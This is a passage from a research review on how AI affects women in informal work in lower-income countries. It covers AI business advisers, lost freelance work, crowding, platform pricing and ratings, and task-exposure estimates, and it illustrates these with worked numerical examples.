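Malik and colleagues collected more detailed answers in an online survey, mostly from graduates. Only 2 per cent of respondents lived in low-income countries, and just over 1 per cent had no more than primary schooling. The most common benefit was saving time, which 69 per cent mentioned, while 18 per cent reported lower costs. Thirty-five per cent trusted AI tools fully and 55 per cent only partly, and many had doubts about privacy, security or reliability. Most of those not yet using AI planned to start.

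Women's membership organisations have published little on AI. SEWA Cooperative Federation's *Decentralized Digital Inclusion for Women's Collectives* draws on the experience of cooperatives linked to SEWA, India's union of self-employed women. It describes the social, economic and technical barriers that informal women workers' businesses face with digital tools in general, and argues for support close to where the women work. Learning what members hope and fear about AI would require a separate survey.

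Caribou, a research firm, studied how self-employed women in India, Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan use WhatsApp, which gives an idea of how many could use an AI adviser that runs on it. In the top segment of its sample, 29 per cent used the app effectively for business, against 6 per cent in the bottom segment. Women who had both a business and a smartphone used WhatsApp for business about as often as men did.

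### Does AI bring records, customers and advice?

Advocates make a broader case than these studies can support. The World Economic Forum article that mentions the tailor in Accra argues that informal workers' main problem is that nobody can see their work, and that AI could verify a craftswoman's skill from photographs, match cleaners to households, and give a nanny a record of good reviews to show the next employer. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's think tank, makes a similar case for the country's 490 million informal workers in its *Roadmap On AI for Inclusive Societal Development* (2025).

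The article gives three present-day examples: the tailor's voice notes, a street vendor in Nairobi who tracks her income through mobile payments, and a cleaner in Manila who negotiates pay through a chatbot. Only the last clearly involves AI. The other two show that informal workers adopt useful digital tools without waiting for a programme, which is encouraging but is weak evidence about AI use.

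The claim about records has little support so far. Otis and colleagues found no clear change in management practices, or in six other aspects of how owners worked, from using their adviser. Malik and colleagues found that 45 per cent of women who used AI for bookkeeping, finance or operations reported higher sales, compared with 25 per cent of those who used it only for other things. But a woman whose business is growing has more reason to keep books, so the difference may reflect which women use AI for accounts rather than an effect of using it. Records could also matter more if lenders accepted them, as Malik and colleagues recommend. The Tanzanian trial, which emphasises credit, may show whether better-informed borrowers get better loans.

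The evidence on whether AI helps informal workers find customers is even weaker. None of these trials has tested whether AI matching brings a domestic worker or seamstress more paid work. A rating system might also harm her, since every later client could see one unfair review.

The claim that AI advice helps business owners is the best tested, and the Kenyan results support it for some owners and contradict it for others. Low-cost business advice was available by phone before AI. *Short Messages Fall Short for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (Mehmood, 2024) reports a trial that randomised access to text-message training among 4,700 Kenyan owners and, as its title indicates, found that the messages fell short. AI may well do better because it can answer a particular question, which a standard text message can't, but the Kenyan AI trial suggests that answering questions is not enough.

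Ng'weno and Dahouei, who work with the consulting firm BFA Global, are more cautious than other advocates. They expect AI to help "semi-formal" workers such as mobile money agents, couriers and health workers, who serve larger organisations that can supply the tools. For traders and farmers, they expect little effect on productivity or employment in the short to medium term. Their main evidence for health workers is a 2019 trial in Uganda, where a programme of community health promoters cut deaths among young children by 27 per cent. That trial tested the whole programme before generative AI existed, so it does not measure what AI adds. Their prediction for traders and farmers fits the Kenyan average, but the weakest businesses can still suffer real losses when the average effect is small.

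### Demand, credit and time

Better advice raises a trader's income only if a lack of advice is limiting it. Suppose the cloth trader has enough customers in a day to sell 12 lengths of cloth, enough stock to sell 20 and enough time to sell 25. She sells 12. An AI assistant that saves her an hour gives her time to serve more buyers, and one that finds her a cheaper loan lets her buy more stock, but neither increases her sales. If it brings in more customers, her sales can rise to 20 before she runs out of stock. Real markets are less rigid, since a fuller stall also attracts customers, but the smallest of the three numbers still matters most.

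In poor places, low demand often limits what businesses earn. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), by Dennis Egger and colleagues, studied transfers of about $1,000 to each of more than 10,000 poor households in rural Kenya, in villages chosen at random. Local businesses took in more money even though their owners invested little more, so they evidently had spare capacity and needed customers with money to spend. An AI adviser can't give customers more money, and if it helps one stall attract buyers from the next, the market as a whole earns no more. The Kampala trial will have to account for this, because its mentor is designed to increase demand.

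The cost of credit also limits many traders, such as the shoe seller in Accra who told WIEGO that high interest kept his stock small. But money alone may not be enough for women. In Sri Lanka, Suresh de Mel, David McKenzie and Christopher Woodruff gave small grants to randomly chosen owners of tiny businesses and found that profits rose a great deal for men but not for women (*Are Women More Credit Constrained?*, 2009). Women kept less of the smaller grants in the business, and many worked in trades with low returns. An AI assistant that helps a woman borrow could therefore leave her with a debt and no extra profit to repay it.

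Lack of time limits women in particular. Respondents to the survey by Malik and colleagues spent about 18 hours a week on care, and three quarters looked after at least one child. An hour saved on messages is valuable to a tired woman even if she earns nothing from it, but it raises her income only if she can use it to work at the stall while there are customers. The Rwandans who wrote to the chatbot in their free time did so at night, when the market is shut in most places.

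## How can AI affect informal workers whose own jobs it cannot do?

An exposure score covers one worker's tasks and leaves out her customers, her competitors and the relatives who share her income. A woman who sells cooked food on a street in Manila scores 0.22 on the ILO–NASK index, so the ILO counts her as not exposed. But if many of her customers answer calls for foreign companies and AI takes over some of those calls, she will sell fewer lunches without using AI herself.

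The table lists four ways AI could change the income of a woman with a low exposure score. Researchers have studied AI's effect on online freelancers directly, but for crowding and customers' spending they have only evidence from earlier shocks, such as trade reforms and recessions.

| Route | How she could lose | How she could gain | Evidence on AI itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services sold abroad | Foreign clients stop buying online work that she or a relative does | AI helps them win better-paid clients | Several studies, with conflicting results |
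| Crowding | Women without office jobs set up in her trade | Growing firms hire some of her competitors | None |
| Customers' spending | Her customers lose their wages | Her customers earn more | None |
| Platforms | An app cuts her price or stops sending her work | An app finds her more work and shortens her journeys | Descriptions and interviews, but hardly any data on earnings |

### Online work for foreign clients

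Some women in lower-income economies type, translate, design or run social media accounts from home for clients abroad, whom they find on marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr. AI can do much of this work, but exposure estimates usually leave it out when it is a woman's second job. Other women depend on a relative who works online. Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, and 18 of them supported their families fully or in part.

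The largest estimate of lost work comes from Betai and Chen (2026), in *Automation without Borders*, who used records from an online marketplace where 91 per cent of transactions cross a border. They asked a GPT model how well generative AI could perform each of more than 2,700 skills, repeating the question 100 times per skill and averaging the answers. Typing, copy typing and proofreading scored above 9 out of 10. They then compared skills before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022:

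ln(Y) = β × After × Exposure + skill effects + week effects + error

Y is the number or value of contracts for a skill that went to workers in developing countries. After is 1 once ChatGPT is released and 0 before. The skill and week effects remove fixed differences between skills and changes that affect the whole marketplace. The estimate of β is −0.608 for the number of contracts and −0.820 for their value. At the average exposure of 0.65, the number of contracts falls by 1 − e^(−0.608 × 0.65), or 33 per cent, and their value by 41 per cent. Betai and Chen's summary gives 34 and 43 per cent. Their results also give 53 per cent for value, but this is probably a change in logarithms that they did not convert to a percentage, since 0.820 × 0.65 is 0.53.

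These percentages compare a skill of average exposure with a hypothetical skill that AI cannot do, so they don't measure how much the whole marketplace shrank. If clients moved money from writing to video work, the method would count both the loss and the gain as part of the gap.

The number of active workers fell by 35 per cent on the same comparison. Those who stayed had 37 per cent fewer contracts each, but each contract was worth 41 per cent more, so they earned about 11 per cent less (0.63 × 1.41 = 0.89), though Betai and Chen could not distinguish this change from zero. The top 1 per cent of workers increased their share of jobs and earnings by 17 to 20 percentage points. The people who lost most were probably those who could no longer find any work on the marketplace, and many beginners offer the typing and proofreading that scored highest.

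Betai and Chen found no effect on workers in developed countries. Other researchers have found smaller effects in poorer countries, or none. In *Lessons from Online Gig Work in India and Indonesia*, a study for the United Nations Development Programme, Natarajan, Barua and colleagues compared job postings for tasks that AI does well with postings for tasks it does less well. After generative AI tools came out, postings for tasks that AI does well fell relative to the others, but the p-value was 0.265, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The workers they interviewed did report less demand for simple jobs. One Indonesian worker said that foreign clients might pay $600 to $900 for a task that local clients pay $200 to $300 for, so a freelancer who has to replace foreign clients with local ones could lose two thirds of her income.

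The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* cites some studies that found AI increased the outsourcing of services to developing countries and others that found no effect, along with Betai and Chen's. AI can also help freelancers reach better clients. According to *Levelling the playing field*, an account of research at the National University of Singapore, freelancers who were not native English speakers lost 1.5 per cent fewer jobs than native speakers after ChatGPT came out, and their total earnings improved by 5.5 per cent relative to native speakers'. Fluent non-native speakers also found more clients in high-income countries. These findings don't contradict Betai and Chen's, because 93.6 per cent of the workers on the marketplace they studied use English as their primary language, so many freelancers in South Asia may have had little language disadvantage for AI to remove.

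Spending data from firms also show a fall, though AI explains only part of it. Ramp Economics Lab's *AI's First Substitution*, based on the records of an American payments company, reports that freelance marketplaces' share of business spending fell from 0.66 per cent in late 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. The comparison starts a year before ChatGPT's release, and the share can fall because firms spend more on other things. But more than half of the businesses that used freelancers in 2022 had stopped entirely.

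### How a client's belief can lower the price

Online workers can lose income even when clients still hire them. Hasan describes a woman who does marketing for foreign clients while caring for her sick mother. When she asked why a client had offered her less, he replied, "I can do this with AI, too." He could justify the lower offer without trying to do the work with AI, as long as the claim sounded plausible.

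One freelancer told Hasan that his community had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars. Designers now charge one, two or three dollars. The freelancer blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then template websites and AI. Hasan calls this an "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but rivals and clients use the same tools, which pushes down prices for everyone. Of the 21 freelancers who used AI, 13 also thought that it was replacing freelance work. But only three of all 30 freelancers in the study directly mentioned pressure on prices, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered what they could charge. Nine of the 30 were women, too few to show whether the pressure affects women differently.

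Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, found a matching change in contract data from Upwork. After ChatGPT's release, in the job categories most exposed to AI, a freelancer's profile became a weaker predictor of whether clients would hire her, and her hourly rate became a stronger one. If skill and experience count for less, a freelancer has to compete on price, which is hardest for someone with no savings.

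### Which online and outsourced jobs are informal?

The table shows which of the main kinds of digital work that women in lower-income economies do for foreign clients usually count as informal.

| Work | Usual status |
|---|---|
| Call centre and back-office jobs in outsourcing firms | Mostly formal, since the firm has a payroll and pays contributions |
| Data labelling for an outsourcing firm | Formal if the firm pays contributions, even on a short contract and low wages |
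| Data labelling or typing through an app, paid by the task | Usually informal |
| Freelance writing, design or translation on a marketplace | Usually informal, but formal for someone who has registered her business |

Call centres are the largest formal employers in the table. Outsourcing firms in the Philippines had 1.8 million workers in 2024, or 3.8 per cent of the country's employment, according to AMRO, an economic research organisation for East and South-East Asia. *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?* (Bjurman Bergman and Wang, 2025) draws on interviews with representatives of 40 firms that export digital services from the Philippines and Uzbekistan, as well as 20 workers and 15 officials and others. The firms described job losses from AI as modest, though concentrated among junior and lower-skilled staff. Because they sell the labour that AI might replace, they have some reason to sound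 reassuring.

AI also creates demand for some digital work. The World Bank found that medium-skill work, such as data entry and analysis, makes up a larger share of job advertisements connected with building AI in low- and middle-income countries (excluding China) than in rich countries. The pay can be very low even in a formal job. In 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers at an outsourcing firm in Nairobi took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI.

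Freelancers have the least protection. Natarajan and colleagues note that most have no unemployment insurance, health benefits or pension. Women who freelance online often do clerical work, data entry, writing and translation. These tasks fit around care duties but are among those AI does best. A call centre worker who loses her job may get notice and severance pay, but a freelancer's clients can stop posting work without giving her either.

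### What happens when displaced workers turn to informal work?

A woman who loses an office job, or never gets one, may start selling food or clothes, or cleaning other people's homes. This work is easy to enter because it takes little money and no employer's permission. If demand doesn't grow with the number of workers, everyone in the trade earns less. Economists call this crowding. Nobody seems to have measured it for AI, but several studies have followed workers after other shocks.

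Brazil cut its import tariffs sharply in the early 1990s, which hurt some regions' industries much more than others'. Rafael Dix-Carneiro and Brian Kovak compared these regions in *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics* (2017) and found that the effect on formal workers' earnings was three times as large after 20 years as after ten. In *Margins of Labor Market Adjustment to Trade* (2019), they found that people in the regions that lost most were at first more likely to have no job, and later more likely to work informally. Vladimir Ponczek and Gabriel Ulyssea (2022) found that in regions where the government enforced labour law weakly, informal work grew more and total employment fell less, so informal work kept some people employed but without the protections of a formal job.

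*The Impact of Robots in Latin America* (2023), by Irene Brambilla and colleagues, reports a similar effect in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, where robots displaced formal wage workers and some of them moved into informal work. Workers can also move from informal to formal jobs. After the United States cut its tariffs on Vietnamese goods in 2001, the share of Viet Nam's manufacturing workers in formal firms rose by 5 percentage points, according to Brian McCaig and Nina Pavcnik (2018). If AI helped a country export more, it might similarly draw women out of informal work.

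These studies show where workers went, but not what happened to the people already there. Indonesia's financial crisis gives some idea. James Smith and colleagues (2002) found that real hourly wages fell by about 40 per cent in a year while the share of people with work hardly changed. Much of that fall came from inflation and lost demand, so crowding alone doesn't explain it. Marieke Kleemans and Jeremy Magruder (2018) came closer to isolating the effect of crowding by using rainfall in Indonesian villages to identify migration unrelated to jobs in the receiving area. Average income in the receiving area fell by 0.97 per cent for each percentage-point rise in migrants' share of the population. Formal employment also fell, while the loss of income was in informal work.

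The imaginary economy used earlier to compare survey errors can also illustrate how large the crowding might be. In it, 10 of 1,000 employed women are clerks and 100 sell from market stalls. Suppose AI replaces all 10 clerks and they all open stalls. If customers spend no more than before, the same takings are split among 110 stalls, and the average trader's takings fall by 9 per cent. If the clerks instead spread across all kinds of informal work, the Indonesian estimate suggests a loss of about 1 per cent for the average worker. Both figures assume that every clerk loses her job, which is extreme. Crowding from AI is likely to be small in a poor country with very few clerks, but it could be much larger around Manila or Bengaluru, where office and call centre work is common.

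Comparisons with earlier shocks are uncertain because those shocks differ from AI. Isis Gaddis and Janneke Pieters (2017) found that tariff cuts in Brazil, which affected factories, reduced men's employment more than women's. AI, however, can do much of the clerical work that women do in offices. A dismissed secretary also has more schooling than most market traders, and may teach, take a shop job or stop looking for work before she considers running a stall. Young women whom firms never hire are even harder to trace, because no survey records them as having lost a job.

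Some evidence suggests that AI will not push many formal workers into informal work. Natarajan and colleagues note that research on such moves is limited, but that a study of Brazilian workers and the history of earlier automation suggest minimal effects. Population growth is a much bigger source of crowding in informal work. According to the Center for Global Development, 1.2 billion young people will reach working age in developing countries over the next decade, and only about 420 million can expect to find a job. Even if AI eliminated every outsourcing job in the Philippines, it would add 1.8 million people to a shortfall of nearly 800 million.

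### What do formal wages pay for?

Women in informal work sell many of their goods and services to people with regular wages. Office workers buy lunch from street stalls, pay someone to wash their clothes and leave their children with a nanny. By changing those wages, AI can also affect women whose own tasks it cannot do.

In this invented example, a call centre employs 500 people, and each spends 3,000 pesos a month on lunches from 50 women who sell food outside. The women have no other customers. Each woman takes in 30,000 pesos a month, spends 60 per cent of it on ingredients and pays 3,000 for her pitch and fuel, which leaves her 9,000. The table shows how her earnings change if call centre workers who lose their jobs stop buying lunch there and those whose pay rises spend proportionally more.

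| What happens at the call centre | Spending on lunches (pesos) | Sellers | Takings per seller | Earnings per seller | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,500,000 | 50 | 30,000 | 9,000 | |
| AI replaces 150 workers | 1,050,000 | 50 | 21,000 | 5,400 | −40% |
| AI replaces 150, and 10 of them start selling food | 1,050,000 | 60 | 17,500 | 4,000 | −56% |
| AI replaces 150, and the others get a 10% rise | 1,155,000 | 50 | 23,100 | 6,240 | −31% |
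| AI replaces nobody, and all 500 get a 10% rise | 1,650,000 | 50 | 33,000 | 10,200 | +13% |

The food sellers lose a larger share of their income than the call centre loses of its staff, because they still have to pay for their pitches. Higher pay at the call centre would raise the sellers' income in the same way, but the remaining 350 workers would need a rise of 43 per cent to make up for 150 lost jobs, since they would have to spend as much on lunch as 500 people did before. Sellers with other customers would lose much less.

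Demand for childcare and cleaning can change more sharply than demand for lunches. A clerk who loses her job to AI has less money for a nanny and more time to look after her child, so the nanny may lose all her work from that family. If AI instead helped a firm grow and hire more women, some of those women would need a nanny for the first time.

Whether wages rise depends on who benefits from higher productivity. If the call centre's foreign clients pay less per call, or its owners keep the savings, the food sellers gain nothing. The World Bank cites early evidence from the European Union that each doubling of AI innovation in a region lowers the share of income that goes to workers by 0.6 to 1.6 per cent. But few of the formal firms it surveyed in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand expected to have fewer employees because of AI. AI could also help informal workers by making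 services cheaper, since families that pay less for tutoring or medical advice have more to spend at the market. The World Bank considers these gains likely but says nobody has measured their full extent.

The evidence on how one group's spending affects other people's incomes comes from studies that are not about AI. In the Kenyan cash transfer study by Dennis Egger and colleagues, each dollar given to poor households raised local economic activity by about 2.5 dollars, and households that received nothing also gained. Enrico Moretti's *Local Multipliers* (2010) estimates that each new manufacturing job in an American city creates 1.6 jobs in local services. Both results show that money earned or received by one group reaches the people who sell to them, but neither shows how large the effect would be for AI. The Kenyan transfers were a one-time inflow of outside money into villages with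 idle capacity, and lost wages might not reduce local activity by as much as the transfers raised it.

### Apps that assign, price and rate the work

Some women find cleaning, cooking, care or delivery work through an app. AI can't do these jobs, but it can determine who gets them and at what price, which researchers call algorithmic management. Natarajan and colleagues explain that in delivery, ride-hailing and domestic work, AI sets prices and plans routes without replacing the worker. On freelance marketplaces, it also matches workers with clients and monitors their performance. Most of these systems predict and rank rather than generate content, so an index of generative AI doesn't cover them.

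Better matching through an app could raise a cleaner's hourly pay without changing her price. Suppose she does three jobs a day for 60 cedis each, and each takes two hours plus an hour of unpaid travel. She earns 180 cedis in nine hours, or 20 an hour. If the app finds her clients closer together and halves the travel, she earns 24 an hour. But the app also controls the price. If it cuts the price to 50 cedis a job, she is back to 20 an hour and the clients keep the gain.

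A platform worker's options depend on whether she has other ways to find work. According to the World Bank, AI strengthens the market power of ride-hailing and delivery platforms. An app with more customers attracts more workers, and the records of their jobs help it set prices better than a smaller rival can. Natarajan and colleagues found that many online freelancers in Indonesia relied on platforms and complained of high fees and opaque matching, while those in India more often found clients by word of mouth, which gave them steadier work.

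Ratings can cut off a worker's income. Suppose an app requires an average of 4.7 stars, and a cleaner has 19 ratings of five stars and one of one star. Her average is 4.8. A second one-star review lowers it to 4.62, and she loses the app's work because two of her 21 clients were unhappy. A client who found her through a neighbour might have discussed the problem with her instead.

Pricing can also disadvantage women even when it ignores their sex. In *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (2021), Cody Cook and colleagues studied more than a million Uber drivers in the United States. Uber's pay formula ignored sex, but women earned about 7 per cent less an hour because they had less experience on the app, drove more slowly and worked at different places and times. Abi Adams-Prassl and colleagues (2025) found that women doing small online tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk earned 20 per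 cent less an hour than men. Women interrupted their work more often, and the gap was concentrated among people with children. Neither study covers women who clean or cook in lower-income economies, but many of them also have heavy care duties, and an app that rewards speed and constant availability would probably penalise them in the same way.

Platforms could make some of this work less informal because they record every job and payment. A government could use those records to collect contributions and extend social insurance. India defined gig workers in its Code on Social Security of 2020 and has slowly begun to extend protection to those who work offline, though hardly at all to online freelancers. Most domestic workers find clients through relatives, neighbours or agents, so they have no such record. A cleaner without a smartphone can't join an app, and if the families she works for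 start using one, she may lose them to women who can.

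## Do forecasts expect AI to replace these workers or assist them?

Under most forecasts, AI will directly replace few women in informal work. The forecasts differ on how many of these women AI will help, and on whether it will remove the office jobs that they or their daughters might have moved into. Each of the four positions in the table combines an estimate of what AI could do with assumptions about who will use it, and none gives both a date and a probability.

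| Position | Expectation | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| ILO, 2025 | Most exposed jobs change and few disappear | The tasks AI cannot do are enough to keep a person in the job |
| Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026 | Office workers in poor countries lose work before others there gain from AI | Firms automate office work even where wages are low, and internet access improves slowly |
| World Bank | Effects are smaller in poorer countries | Effects depend mostly on a country's own jobs and infrastructure |
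| World Economic Forum article and NITI Aayog | AI raises informal workers' earnings | Workers lack records, advice and contacts, and they keep the gains |

The ILO bases its expectation on how few occupations consist almost entirely of tasks that AI could do. In the lower exposure gradients, a person would still have to do part of the work, so the job should survive, though a firm may need fewer people. This reasoning fits a market trader who works alone better than a shop assistant, because the trader has no colleagues to take over what remains of her job.

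del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, three of whom work at the ILO, are more cautious. In their view it is still unclear whether exposure helps or harms workers.

The World Bank bases its position on the jobs people hold. Egana-delSol and Vargas-Faulbaum (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, attribute the lower exposure of poorer countries partly to manual and face-to-face work and partly to poor access to electricity and the internet. These are good reasons to expect AI to do little of a cleaner's work, but weaker reasons to expect little effect on her income. The lost outsourcing work and cheaper services that the World Bank discusses in its *World Development Report 2026* can affect her too.

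Informal work did not always protect people from earlier technology. Egana-delSol and Vargas-Faulbaum cite a study of post-pandemic Chile which found that automation affected informal employees three times as much as formal ones. Employers can dismiss informal employees without severance pay, which may explain part of the difference. The finding suggests a risk for an unregistered shop assistant, but it has little bearing on a trader who works for herself.

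The claim that AI will raise earnings has the least evidence, since the Kenyan trial of an AI adviser found no clear effect on average.

### Will AI do office work before poor countries have office jobs?

Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler fear that AI will do many clerical tasks before poorer countries have created the office jobs that helped women into paid work elsewhere. They call this the "white-collar bypass" and compare it to premature deindustrialisation, in which a country's factory employment starts to shrink when the country is much poorer than Britain or Germany was when theirs did.

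If AI keeps poor countries from adding office jobs, the women who lose most would be those who do not hold such jobs today. Suppose a poor country has 5 million employed women, of whom 2 per cent, or 100,000, are clerks. If clerical work grew there as it did in countries that developed earlier, in 25 years it might have 8 million employed women, of whom 8 per cent, or 640,000, would be clerks. If AI prevented half of the 540,000 new jobs, 270,000 women would have to find other work, although no firm had dismissed anyone. An exposure estimate made today would include only the 100,000 current clerks. Many of the 270,000 would probably trade, sew or clean, and compete with women who already do.

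The argument holds only if poor countries would otherwise have followed the older path, their firms will find AI cheaper than clerks, and AI won't create enough new office jobs to compensate. Low wages make the second condition less certain. Suppose an AI tool costs $20 a month and saves 40 per cent of a clerk's time. If she earns $3,000 a month, the firm saves $1,200. If she earns $150, it saves $60, and the $40 left after paying for the tool must also cover setup and correcting its mistakes. Low wages would therefore slow automation in Bamako compared with Paris, but they would not stop it if the tool became cheaper or could do the whole job.

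Some early evidence suggests that AI affects new entrants to the workforce first. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler cite an American study in which employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13 per cent relative to less exposed workers of the same age. In Denmark, however, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report effects on employment and pay of less than 1 per cent. Both findings come from high-income countries, so they are weak evidence about what will happen in Mali.

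Fast internet had the opposite effect in Africa. Egana-delSol and Vargas-Faulbaum cite Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen (2019), who found that it raised employment there, particularly in more skilled occupations. But AI can do many of the office jobs that fast internet helped workers do. The bypass is a plausible risk, but nobody has observed it yet. A good test would compare the share of employed women who hold clerical jobs in countries that reached a given income level before AI spread with the share in countries that reach it afterward.

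### Can cheaper AI enlarge the informal sector?

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) uses a mathematical model of an economy to show that the same fall in the price of AI can either create formal jobs or push people into informal work. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and formal workers, which measures how readily firms switch from one to the other when their relative price changes. For example, self-checkout machines are close substitutes for cashiers, while autopilot complements pilots because an airline that buys it still needs someone to fly the plane.

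In the model, formal firms combine workers, machinery and imported AI, while informal workers use only their labour. Workers can move freely between the two sectors. The simulation lowers the price of AI by 1 per cent. If AI substitutes for formal workers, firms need fewer of them and more people move into informal work. If AI complements them, formal employment, wages and output grow.

Informal workers can gain without using AI, because of how the model sets the price of what they sell:

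pᵢ = [((1 − ω) ÷ ω) × (C_f ÷ Cᵢ)]^(1 ÷ η)

Here pᵢ is the price of informal goods relative to formal ones, and C_f and Cᵢ are the amounts of formal and informal goods that households consume. The weight of formal goods in household spending is ω, and η measures how easily households switch between the two. Suppose η is 0.5, which means switching is difficult. If households consume 2 per cent more formal goods and the same amount of informal ones, the relative price of informal goods rises by about 4 per cent. If displaced workers instead produce 2 per cent more informal goods, that price falls by about 4 per cent. A cooked-food seller gains in the first case and loses in the second, although her own tasks are the same in both.

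Montes-Rojas and colleagues fitted their model to Latin America, where about half of workers are informal, so it doesn't describe a country where nine in ten are. They treat all workers as members of one household, so they can't compare women with men or established traders with newcomers. They also assume that only formal firms use AI, which leaves out traders who use an AI assistant on their phones. The model is therefore most useful for identifying what forecasters need to know. A forecast that AI will help informal workers by growing the economy depends on AI and formal workers being complements, and nobody has measured whether they are in the poorest countries.

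### How the Global Automation Atlas works

Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, assess whether ordinary workplaces in a particular country could automate a particular task in 2026, whereas the ILO gives each occupation the same score everywhere. They cover 18,797 O\*NET tasks in 124 countries, about 2.33 million combinations, and include every kind of automation, from accounting software to robots.

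Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made each judgement separately, using a short description of the task, the name of the country and a long set of instructions. These included an instruction to ignore leading firms, isolated pilots and projects that depend on donors. The model gave each task one of four exposure levels, and Garg and colleagues count a task as exposed at level 2 or 3. The examples in the table are illustrations based on the cloth trader in Accra, not labels from the Atlas.

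| Level | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Technology cannot save a worthwhile amount of labour | Hanging and folding cloth |
| 1 | Technology helps, but the person does about as much work as before | Suggesting a colour for a wedding |
| 2 | Technology takes over a meaningful part and a person remains central | Answering customers' messages |
| 3 | Technology takes over most of the task | Adding up the day's takings |

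The model also labelled each exposed task by how technology would mainly affect the worker. "Substitution-only" means technology would mainly replace her effort. "Augmentation-only" means it would mainly make her more productive while she remains central to the task. "Balanced-both" means either could happen, depending on how people organise the work. Separately, the model recorded whether AI was essential or ordinary software and machinery would be enough.

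The definition of exposure suits employees better than own-account workers such as traders. Garg and colleagues instruct the model to treat a task as exposed if typical employers would use less human labour for it, but own-account workers have no employer to make that decision. Advice that raises a trader's sales without saving her any work would probably be rated level 1, so the estimates would not count the main benefit that advocates of AI for informal workers hope for.

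### Which tasks can technology replace in poor countries?

In low-income countries, 43.2 per cent of all task-country pairs are exposed under the American label but not under the local one, compared with 6.7 per cent in high-income countries. Since about 57 per cent of tasks are exposed on average in the United States and Canada, a task exposed there has roughly one chance in four of being exposed in a low-income country. According to the model, for example, software could help to prepare school reports on pupils in China but not in Chad, where school records are too fragmented and too dependent on paper.

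The difference changes the ranking of occupations as well as their level of exposure. On average, seven of the ten most exposed occupations in high-income countries are also in the top ten in the United States, compared with fewer than five in low-income countries. The next table shows the share of exposed tasks in the broad occupational groups where many women work informally, with office clerks for comparison.

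| Occupational group | Low-income | Lower-middle-income | High-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 56% | 78% | 92% |
| Sales workers, including market traders | 22% | 43% | 69% |
| Street sellers and street services | 16% | 33% | 57% |
| Food, garment and woodworking trades, including dressmakers | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| Food preparation assistants | 7% | 23% | 66% |
| Cleaners and helpers | 6% | 20% | 55% |
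| Personal care workers, including nannies | 6% | 17% | 35% |

Exposure is very low for most of these groups in the poorest countries and two to three times as high in lower-middle-income countries. The figures come from American task lists matched to international occupations. O\*NET's nearest category for a street vendor also includes door-to-door and newspaper sellers, so the 16 per cent estimate is a rough guess at best for a woman selling fried dough.

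Garg and colleagues find that substitution-only tasks outnumber augmentation-only tasks in all 124 countries. Their regional averages, given in the table as tasks per 100, show how much the overall balance depends on tasks that fall in neither group.

| Countries | Substitution only | Could go either way | Augmentation only | Not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income, sub-Saharan Africa | 7 | 7 | 1 | 85 |
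| Lower-middle-income, sub-Saharan Africa | 10 | 15 | 2 | 73 |
| Lower-middle-income, South Asia | 13 | 22 | 3 | 62 |
| High-income, Europe and Central Asia | 21 | 30 | 6 | 44 |

In poor countries, technology would replace a larger share of exposed tasks than in rich countries, but a smaller share of all tasks. In low-income African countries, 44 per cent of exposed tasks are substitution-only, or 7 of every 100 tasks overall. In high-income Europe and Central Asia, the figures are 37 per cent of exposed tasks and 21 of every 100 tasks overall.

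In the poorest countries, more than half of exposed tasks are exposed to simple rule-based software, such as a payroll or billing program, rather than to AI. AI is essential to about 6 per cent of all tasks in low-income countries, compared with 43 per cent in high-income ones.

### Women and substitution

Women are more likely than men to work in occupations that face substitution. For 88 countries, Garg and colleagues weighted each occupation's share of substitution-only tasks, which technology would mainly replace, by the number of women and men in it. The resulting share is higher for women by an average of 1.77 percentage points. In low-income countries the gap is 1.07 points, so the average employed woman there has about one more such task in every 100 than the average employed man.

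The gap comes from the occupations women work in. If each occupation had its worldwide average exposure, the gap in low-income countries would be 1.76 points. But the occupations that employ relatively many women are less exposed there than elsewhere, which narrows the gap by 0.69 points. When the researchers compared industries instead of occupations, women in low-income countries again had slightly higher exposure, but that result covers only four countries.

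Garg and colleagues, like the ILO, give women and men in the same occupation the same score, so they may overstate the gap for the same reason. Even if the one-point gap is accurate, it is too small to support the claim that technology threatens women in poor countries much more than men.

### Why the result for informality changes sign

Countries with more informal work have fewer exposed tasks, but a larger share of those tasks is substitution-only. But after adjusting for income per head across 92 countries, Garg and colleagues find that more informality goes with a smaller substitution-only share. A made-up example with four countries shows how both findings can be true.

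| Country | Income | Informal share of employment | Substitution-only share of exposed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 90% | 46% |
| B | Low | 70% | 50% |
| C | High | 50% | 34% |
| D | High | 30% | 38% |

Across all four countries, informality and substitution rise together, but this mostly reflects the difference between rich and poor countries, since the two poor ones have more of both. Among countries with the same income, the more informal one has the smaller substitution share. This comparison comes closer to isolating informality, though the countries could still differ in other ways.

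Garg and colleagues suggest that making work formal may raise the cost of labour, giving firms more reason to replace workers, and that formal firms may have the finance and written records that make automation easier. Both ideas are reasonable, but their adjustment for income could also explain part of the reversal. They assumed that the substitution-only share has a straight-line relationship with the logarithm of income per head. Their regional averages look more like a step, with a share between 44 and 52 per cent in low-income countries and between 33 and 38 per cent in every richer group. A straight line through a step predicts too high a share for lower-middle-income countries. Those countries are also more informal than a straight line would predict, with rates of about 80 per cent. Together, these two errors would make informality appear to go with less substitution even if it had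 no effect.

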